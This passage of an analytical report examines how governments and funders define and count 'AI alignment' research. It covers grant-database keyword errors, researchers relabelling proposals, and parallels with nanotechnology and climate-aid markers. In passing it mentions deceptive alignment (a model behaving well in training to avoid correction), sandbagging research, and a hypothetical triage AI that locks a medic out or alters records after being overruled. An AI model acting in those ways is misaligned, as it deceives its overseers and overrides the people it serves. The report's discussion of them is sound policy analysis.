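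Another project uses "deceptive alignment" in an unusual sense. AI safety researchers normally use the term for a model that behaves well in training to avoid being corrected, while keeping other goals. For this project, Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, will study AI systems that express sympathy they don't have, and whether this leads people in healthcare to trust them too much. The usual meaning requires a hidden goal, but a chatbot trained to sound caring could mislead patients without one.

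The European project with the clearest label is alignAI, a network that will train 17 doctoral candidates. Its core, according to CORDIS, is "the alignment of LLMs [large language models] with human values". The network studies which values are relevant and how to build them into the models, emphasizing explainability and fairness. Nine of the candidates work on education, mental health and news, in teams that pair social scientists with technical researchers. The Technical University of Munich leads the project, which runs from September 2024 to August 2028, according to Idiap's *ALIGNAI*.

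### What success would look like

These programmes, together with those in Britain, use "alignment" in at least four ways that concern AI behaviour. Other fields add many more.

| Meaning | What success looks like | Example of public funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a user's intent | The system does what its user asked for and meant | AI Forge's challenge on steerability, under the name "control" |
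| Avoiding dangerous autonomous action | The system doesn't attempt serious harm, or can't carry it out | UK Alignment Project |
| Matching particular people's judgement | The system chooses as a trusted expert would | In the Moment |
| Complying with social or state values | The system behaves as a community or government thinks it should | NSFC's call, alignAI, Possnig's project |
| Unrelated technical uses | Two things line up, such as two DNA sequences | Genetics research |

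A system can succeed under one meaning of alignment and fail under another. For example, the thief and the person who intervened might arrive at a field hospital that has an AI triage system. The medic using the system wants to treat the thief first because the thief is losing more blood. The system's designers matched it to a respected commander who thinks criminals should wait. The country's law requires hospitals to treat patients by medical need.

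Recommending the other patient would match the commander's judgement but go against the user's intent and society's rules, and recommending the thief would do the reverse. The dangerous autonomous actions that concern UK AISI would be closer to the system locking the medic out of the medicine cabinet, or altering the patient records after the medic overruled it. Neither recommendation is an action of that kind, so a system that behaves perfectly in AISI's sense could still give the medic advice that many people would find abhorrent.

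User intent and social values conflict in more ordinary settings too. A pupil might ask the school's assistant for a full answer when parents have voted for it to give hints. Possnig's project would count a refusal as alignment, whereas a funder who cared only about users would count it as failure. Research on each kind of alignment is still useful because developers usually need some of both, but a government can't say how well alignment research is going without specifying which kind it means.

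### What a keyword search finds

There is no published count of how often a search for "alignment" in grant databases returns the wrong projects. CIFAR has published a description of each of the 18 grants in its two rounds of Catalyst awards, so they can serve as a small test. The word appears in four of the descriptions. The table lists those four grants and two others that a search would miss. Alignment and control are judged by what each project would change about an AI system's behaviour.

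| Project | Lead researchers | Sum | "Alignment" in description | Alignment or control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate and reasoning about norms | Hadfield | C$100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Formal rules for AI agents | McIlraith | C$100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Democratic alignment | Possnig, Creager and Lamba | Up to C$140,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Performative empathy | Inzlicht | Up to C$140,000 | Yes | No |
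| Explanations and a guardrail for AI agents | Bengio | C$100,000 | No | Yes |
| Engineers' control of coding assistants | Cheung and Guo | C$100,000 | No | Arguably |

A search would therefore put alignment spending at up to C$480,000. Reading the descriptions gives C$440,000 to C$540,000, depending on whether the coding project counts. The totals are close only because the errors cancel out. Someone using the same search to find alignment researchers would find a psychologist who studies empathy but not Yoshua Bengio.

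Bengio's grant is especially hard to classify. It funds research into the hidden reasons behind a model's outputs, with the aim of building a guardrail that monitors AI agents. This is close to LawZero's Scientist AI project, which won money from the UK fund. CIFAR listed the Canadian grant under trustworthy and interpretable language models, so similar research with the same scientist behind it counts as alignment in the UK but might not in Canada.

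Searching for "align" rather than "alignment" would also find a project on certifying AI for professional work, because the researchers hope AI will stay "aligned with human welfare". Adding "AI" to a search for "alignment" removes grants for aligning telescope mirrors, but not genetics grants that involve a neural network. In machine learning, the word can also mean matching images to captions or words in one language to words in another. In European digital programmes, it can mean making a product comply with regulations.

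A search for "alignment" at DARPA finds In the Moment but misses AI Forge, even though AI Forge's research is much more like the Alignment Project's.

A search for the word "alignment" can miss substantial funding for similar work. *Creation of Interdisciplinary System Foundation for a Symbiotic and Collaborative Society*, a 2025 call from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), warns that advanced AI could lead to "loss of human control". JST invited research on codes of conduct that stop AI from threatening people and on ways to manage large groups of AI systems. It expected the resulting AI to "function as intended", which is almost the UK government's short definition of alignment. But the call doesn't use the word "alignment" or list "AI safety" among its keywords. Each team could request up to 300 million yen (roughly £1.5 million), more than the Alignment Project's usual maximum,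 over as long as five and a half years.

The Japanese programme's call also covers work outside alignment, including swarm intelligence, software that lets different AI systems work together, and ways to stop people from relying on AI so much that they think less for themselves. *Realization of a safe and comfortable society*, the objective set by the education and science ministry (MEXT) behind the call, mentions AI systems that interact "for their own purpose" and may behave unexpectedly, but the ministry's main aim is to help people and AI work together. An analyst would have to read the individual awards to know how much alignment research JST paid for.

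Searching across languages is also difficult. The Chinese word for alignment, 对齐, is also the everyday word for lining up text in a document, and an English search won't find it. Searching for related topics instead brings in too much. *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), the guide to a major Chinese research plan, describes work to address deep learning's poor interpretability and robustness, two words that also appear in AI Forge's headings. But the plan's core questions are about the theory of deep learning, methods that need less labelled data, and applications in science. Most of that work would help people build better AI whether or not they worried about its goals.

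Official subject categories don't solve the problem either. CORDIS assigns projects to scientific fields by a partly automatic analysis of their text, so its categories depend on how researchers describe their work.

### When wrong totals matter

Little money probably goes to the wrong projects because alignment has different meanings, since reviewers in a single call usually know which one they are using. DARPA defined 19 terms in the In the Moment call, including "alignment score", and a proposal to prove a theorem about debate would not have been funded. NSFC told applicants to state at the top of their applications which of the six directions they were addressing.

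CIFAR's second call is harder to judge because it listed "AI alignment" as a priority but also asked about a very wide range of social questions. A panel might have had to choose between a study of lying AI agents and a study of what fairness means in different cultures, both accurately labelled as alignment. CIFAR gave 35% of the marks to potential social impact, the largest share for any criterion, and none specifically to relevance to misaligned AI. But it had said clearly that it wanted social scientists and humanities scholars to study AI's social effects, so funding a study of chatbot empathy was reasonable.

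Joint funds could have more trouble, since each partner may define alignment differently. When Canada joined the UK's Alignment Project, Government of Canada (2025) described alignment as making advanced AI work "in a reliable and beneficial way". Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, described it as keeping AI consistent with "human interests and values". Either description could cover a better medical chatbot. The difference seems to have done little harm, because the call used UK AISI's research areas regardless of which country provided the money.

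People who add up spending across countries are the most likely to make mistakes. Canada's total could be C$480,000, from the keyword search, or C$27 million, the budget for the whole CIFAR research programme. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the programme would address known current and emerging risks before longer-term threats to humanity, so most of the C$27 million is unlikely to be for alignment in the British sense. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, gives a third possible figure, the C$2.4 million that CIFAR awarded to 12 safety projects in 2025.

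International totals can also count the same project twice. Brooks reports that the four Canadian projects in the UK fund, which receive C$165,000 each for the first year, brought CIFAR's own programme to 16 projects. Adding CIFAR's 16 to the UK's 60 would give 76 projects, when there were only 72.

Commercial guides make similar mistakes. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* promises to guide researchers to $200 million in safety grants. It lists $60 million from two Google.org programmes, for government innovation and scientific breakthroughs, although Granted AI acknowledges that neither is exclusively for safety. If the $200 million includes this money, 30% of it could go to projects unrelated to alignment. An official who quotes the total may not realise this, though researchers will when they read the calls.

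Totals that include the wrong programmes or miss relevant ones could affect where money goes, even if every sum in them is accurate. Suppose a finance ministry is considering a £20 million alignment fund and asks what other countries already spend. An adviser who counts In the Moment and all of CIFAR's programme might conclude that the field is well supported and recommend spending the money elsewhere. Another adviser, who searches only for "alignment" and misses AI Forge and the Japanese call, might exaggerate how neglected the field is.

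Funders could prevent much of this with little effort by publishing one more sentence with each award, saying which behaviour of an AI system the project is meant to change, measure or contain. For Inzlicht's study, that behaviour might be a chatbot expressing sympathy in ways that distort medical decisions. For Bengio's, it might be an agent taking harmful actions unless something stops it. Analysts could then choose which behaviours to count, whatever each country calls the research.

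## How researchers adapt their proposals to a funding label

Publishing the purpose of each award would help only if researchers described their work accurately, and a funding label gives them a reason not to. Suppose a statistician who develops ways to detect falsified results in drug trials reads about a new alignment fund. The statistician might redirect their research by starting a project on detecting false reports by AI agents. They might instead relabel it, continuing to work on drug trials but adding a paragraph about how the method might one day catch a dishonest AI. Or they might decide that the fund is meant for other people and not apply.

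Relabelling can be honest. If the statistician's method already works on AI agents' reports, the new description gives the funder true and useful information. But because the method already exists, the grant may fund work that would have happened without it.

In *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) sorts these responses into four kinds: changing the resource environment, finding ways to acquire resources, finding ways to use them, and adapting the content of the research. For example, the statistician might persuade a funder to widen its next call, apply to three funders at once, or win an alignment grant and spend some of the staff time on finishing the drug-trial work. Even an expert reviewer couldn't spot that last plan in the proposal, but the Alignment Project gets some protection against it by paying only after teams report on their milestones.

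Private money can have similar effects. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers at a Danish public university, one in privately funded centres and one in an ordinary department. As funding became concentrated on fewer specialties, researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their work.

### The price of a new direction

Not applying is probably the most common response to a targeted call. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists respond when the US National Institutes of Health, a large funder of medical research, invites proposals on a specific topic. The study compared whether scientists applied with how close each call was to their earlier work and how much money it offered.

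A scientist's closeness to a call's topic affected whether they applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. The effect drops very steeply, since a scientist at the 80th percentile is already closer to the topic than most of their colleagues.

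The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million. The published abstract gives no figure but still calls the costs of switching large. It adds that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

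At those prices, the UK's Alignment Project, which averaged about £450,000 per project, could not have paid many researchers to change direction. But a mathematician has no laboratory to refit, and UK AISI also made the change smaller by describing its problems in the language of each discipline. A complexity theorist who proves a theorem about debate is still doing complexity theory, and so might count as close to the call without having heard of alignment. If Myers's results carry over, describing the problems this way did more to attract outsiders than a larger maximum grant would have.

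### What applying changes

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied how scientists' research changes after they apply to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They followed grant winners, unsuccessful applicants, and similar scientists in the same fields who hadn't applied, and measured how each group's research topics moved relative to the topic of the call.

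Applicants shifted their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did. Winners and rejected applicants shifted at about the same rate, so the grant had no detectable effect on the direction of their research.

One explanation is that spending a month reading about a subject and finding collaborators for an application may lead someone to keep working on that subject after a rejection. The other is that applicants applied because they were already turning towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have fully separated these effects.

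The Alignment Project rejected more than 740 applications, so if applying changes people's research, the call may have drawn hundreds of researchers a little closer to alignment at almost no cost. But it may have changed little, even among the winners, if applicants were already moving towards alignment. AISI suggested that applicants rejected from its earlier schemes reuse their proposals, so some of them probably changed only how they described their research.

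A comparison of topics can't entirely rule out relabelling either, since it relies on what scientists write. If the statistician began to mention AI agents in the introduction to every paper on drug trials, the research would look closer to an alignment call. Language models have also made such rewriting almost effortless, so a proposal's wording is now weaker evidence of what its authors will do. But the same models make it easier to learn a new subject, which should also make it easier for researchers to actually change direction.

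### Nanotechnology and its two visions

*Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) describes how some labels link laboratory work with political goals. Scientists use such a term to promise something society wants, officials use it to justify a budget, and it comes to cover many kinds of research. "Alignment" fits this description fairly well, since AISI's agenda ranges from cryptography to cognitive science. Rip and Voß write that scientists anticipate what is on the policy agenda and adjust their proposals in content "and definitely in terms of terminology".

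The main example is nanotechnology, which concerns structures measured in billionths of a metre. In the 1990s, many scientists who worked at this scale called their work materials science or chemistry. After President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, scientists began to stress the word "nanotechnology" in funding proposals, and research centres put it in their names. Publishers had launched 18 nanotechnology journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Advocates now also list the 1986 Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope as a highlight of nanotechnology, although neither the press release nor the winners' lecture used the word.

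Eric Drexler had already popularised the label "nanotechnology" in the 1980s for "molecular manufacturing", in which tiny machines would build products by placing molecules one by one. His Foresight Institute held conferences and attracted followers. The chemist Richard Smalley, who later became one of Drexler's best-known critics, acknowledged that the vision had inspired him.

Once nanotechnology had a large budget, it mattered who could claim the name. Rip and Voß write that the new mainstream had to exclude Drexler's project, and it became common to dismiss molecular manufacturing as science fiction. Drexler answered that the mainstream work was superficial and that his own was the real nanotechnology, but he lost the dispute over the name.

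Drexler's side argued that the public had heard about a revolution and paid for ordinary chemistry. This is partly right. Supporters of the initiative promised a third industrial revolution, and policy documents around the world repeated talk of trillion-dollar markets. Major innovations came slowly, and the practical results included coatings, dirt-repellent textiles and reinforced tennis racquets. But Rip and Voß trace many of the promises to Mihael Roco, an adviser at the US National Science Foundation, who spoke about nanotechnology in general rather than about molecular machines, so the promises were not simply Drexler's under another name.

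The chemists replied that Drexler's vision could not work. Smalley argued that a machine can't place single atoms because its "fingers", which are also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler responded that his designs needed no such fingers, and pointed to the molecular machinery in living cells.

If Smalley was right, the officials did well to fund conventional research, however misleading the publicity was, and the case can count as a success of scientific review. It can count as a failure of labelling if Drexler was right, because the label attracted money and then cut off the work it originally described. Counting grants would not show which of them was right.

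Rip and Voß also describe a later change in the opposite direction. At first the label protected scientists' freedom to follow their own interests, but by the late 2000s politicians wanted results. A Dutch programme that had presented its themes as basic research with some possible applications gave way to one that had to relate much of its work to energy, water, health and food. The new programme also faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on research related to nanotechnology's risks. Relabelling may therefore lead to some redirection of research later, if the funder keeps paying and starts to ask what the money has produced.

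The article is good evidence that scientists and institutes changed the names they used. It is weaker evidence of how much the research changed, because it relies on other people's histories and on its two writers' own experience of the fields. They acknowledge that they received some of the new funding.

### Climate aid and its markers

Studies of climate aid provide numbers that are missing from the history of nanotechnology. Since 1998, donor governments in the OECD have applied "Rio markers" to their own aid projects to record which ones serve international environmental agreements, including the one on climate change.

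Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked the climate marker in a database of 636,962 aid activities by 21 donors between 1995 and 2008. They searched the project descriptions for keywords, read the results, and discarded most of them because the keywords appeared in unrelated contexts. They also reviewed 8,854 projects that donors had marked but the search had not found.

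Michaelowa and Michaelowa agreed with the label for 41% of the 10,414 projects that donors had marked as relevant to climate change. Another 31% were clearly unrelated to climate change, and the descriptions of the remaining 28% were too thin to tell. The clear errors included a study of elephant calls, a tobacco control project and a Belgian festival of love films. Belgium had also marked a project on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo, a mistake similar to counting research on genome alignment as AI alignment.

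Donors also failed to mark 12,238 relevant projects, more than they had marked in total. But most of the projects they missed were about adapting to climate change, and at the time the marker officially covered only efforts to reduce greenhouse gases. Only 27% of the marked projects met that stricter definition.

Much of this was carelessness or confusion, but not all of it. *Confusion reigns over climate aid as rich nations overstate projects* (Rowling, 2010) reports that researchers found false marking more likely in countries where people cared about the environment but knew less about climate issues, and where the bureaucracy was weaker. It was less likely under governments that favoured ecological policies. Governments gain most from appearing to act when their voters are concerned about the environment but poorly informed about climate issues.

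The OECD objected to the method, pointing out that keywords miss relevant projects, that officials may know more about a project than its public description reveals, and that counting projects gives one worth a few thousand dollars the same weight as one worth $100 million (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*). Marking had also been voluntary for most of the period.

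Weikmans and colleagues read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as climate adaptation in 2012. They found that 66% did not explicitly target adaptation, and that only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion donors reported appeared to be genuine. Among the projects that didn't fit the label, those with some other environmental purpose outnumbered those with none by two to one. Most errors therefore involved related work, as when a reliability project is placed in an alignment fund, and unrelated projects such as film festivals were less common.

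However, Weikmans and colleagues had only the public descriptions. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (Borst, Wencker and Niekler, 2022) estimates how much this matters. Borst and colleagues trained a language model to imitate the Weikmans team's judgements, and it flagged 75% of 46,280 projects from the five largest donors as overreported. On a sample of 117 projects that experts had assessed using detailed project information, the model flagged 54% and the experts 22%. Correcting for this difference reduced the overall estimate from 75% to 32%.

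| Check | Evidence | Marked projects | Share judged wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michaelowa and Michaelowa | Public descriptions, by keyword and by hand | 10,414 | 31%, with another 28% unclear |
| Weikmans and colleagues | Public descriptions, by hand | 5,200 | 66% |
| Borst and colleagues, before correction | Public descriptions, by language model | 46,280 | 75% |
| Borst and colleagues, after correction | Estimate of what experts with fuller information would find | 46,280 | 32% |

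The rows aren't strictly comparable, partly because Borst and colleagues also count projects whose donors exaggerated how central adaptation was. The corrected figure is also very uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 20% to 48%. Even so, more than half of the apparent overreporting may come from short descriptions rather than false labels. Sorting the UK's 60 alignment grants by their public summaries would probably introduce a similar bias, since a summary can easily leave out a link to misaligned AI that the full proposal explains.

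Labels can also change over time while the work stays the same. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* tested this on the UK foreign ministry's projects by training a model on those the ministry labelled as climate-related in 2022, then applying the model to earlier years. The ministry's official figures showed a 34% rise in climate finance since 2016, but the rise was only 7% when the 2022 standard was applied to every year.

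Some of the extra labelling probably corrected earlier omissions, and some may reflect real changes to projects. The Center for Global Development notes that adapting existing projects to fit climate goals may be good but isn't the same as new money for climate action. The markers were never meant to measure climate finance. According to Carbon Brief's *COP29*, they were used because there was no official guidance on what counts.

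### How far this applies to alignment

None of these studies covered AI grants, so applying them to alignment means extrapolating from medicine, Swedish research and foreign aid. The climate case is probably the least similar to the UK's selection process. Aid agencies labelled their own projects, got the credit, and faced no systematic checks. In the Alignment Project, outsiders did the labelling. Experts who gained nothing from a false label read every application, and they would have rejected one as unrelated to alignment as the Belgian film festival was to climate.

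Projects that almost fit the label are a more realistic danger. Alignment is younger than climate policy and its boundaries are less settled, so reviewers may sincerely disagree about whether a privacy project or a faster optimiser qualifies. When most applications don't fit the label, reviewers can admit many such projects even with a low error rate, as in the invented example of the two calls.

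No government is going to reorganise its aid budget around a £27 million fund, and AISI's staff could reread every winning proposal, which no one could do with half a million aid projects. But for a theorist who usually relies on small grants, £500,000 is easily enough to justify spending a weekend rewriting a proposal to fit the label.

The climate studies apply much more directly to how governments later report their spending. A ministry that announces a total for alignment research has classified its own projects, as the aid donors did, and the cause's popularity gives it the same reason to count generously. Definitions also widen, as AISI's did between 2025 and 2026. Suppose a government reports £20 million of alignment research in one year and £30 million two years later. If the newer definition would have put the first figure at £28 million, the real increase is 7%, not 50%. Recalculating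 the old total under the new definition would take an afternoon and prevent most of the confusion.

AISI is also well placed to study how its applicants responded, because it has more than 800 expressions of interest. It could compare the publications of winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers who never applied, as Mancuso and Broström did. A subject expert would then have to read a sample of the papers to see whether the methods and experiments had changed, which would suggest redirection, or only the introductions, which would suggest relabelling.

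### The dispute over dilution

People who worry about advanced AI can reasonably disagree about whether large public funding for alignment is desirable. Some fear that the money will attract people who care more about the grant than the problem, and that their work will crowd out research on the most serious risks. Safetywashing adds to this worry, because universities can benefit from it as well as companies.

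A few weak projects would do little damage by themselves. A bigger problem is that newcomers go on to review later proposals. Suppose a field has 100 specialists and a generous fund attracts 300 newcomers. A panel of five picked at random from all 400 would have a specialist majority only about one time in ten. The panel may honestly believe that alignment means whatever its members work on. Something like this happened to Drexler. He had made a word famous, but he lost control of it once better-established scientists had a reason to use it.

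Every specialist was once a newcomer, and AISI's alignment team argued that there is far more theoretical work than current researchers can do. Bergemann and colleagues' result on sandbagging, which came about seven months after the awards, is a good example of what outsiders can add.

Newcomers to a field can also be right when its founders are wrong. If Smalley's objections to Drexler's vision of nanotechnology were sound, the field gained from the arrival of people who didn't share that vision. Alignment researchers should want the same scrutiny, particularly of favoured approaches such as debate. Unlike Drexler, they already have cases to show sceptics, because OpenAI has reported misalignment in its own models. Newcomers can study those cases without first accepting predictions about more powerful systems.

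The benefit of attracting newcomers therefore depends largely on how long they stay. Someone who works on alignment for a decade will probably become a specialist, whatever first attracted them, but someone who leaves after a year has used up a grant and a good deal of an expert's time, and may have only just begun to understand the problem. Myers found that researchers strongly prefer topics close to their earlier work, which suggests that many will return to their old fields when the money stops. Repeated funding would give them a reason to continue, and would let reviewers turn away those who had only changed their vocabulary. By this reasoning, a single large round is a poor way to build a field, because it pays the whole cost of bringing people in and then gives them little reason to stay. That makes AISI's decision not to hold a second round in 2026 more worrying than any individual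 award in the first.
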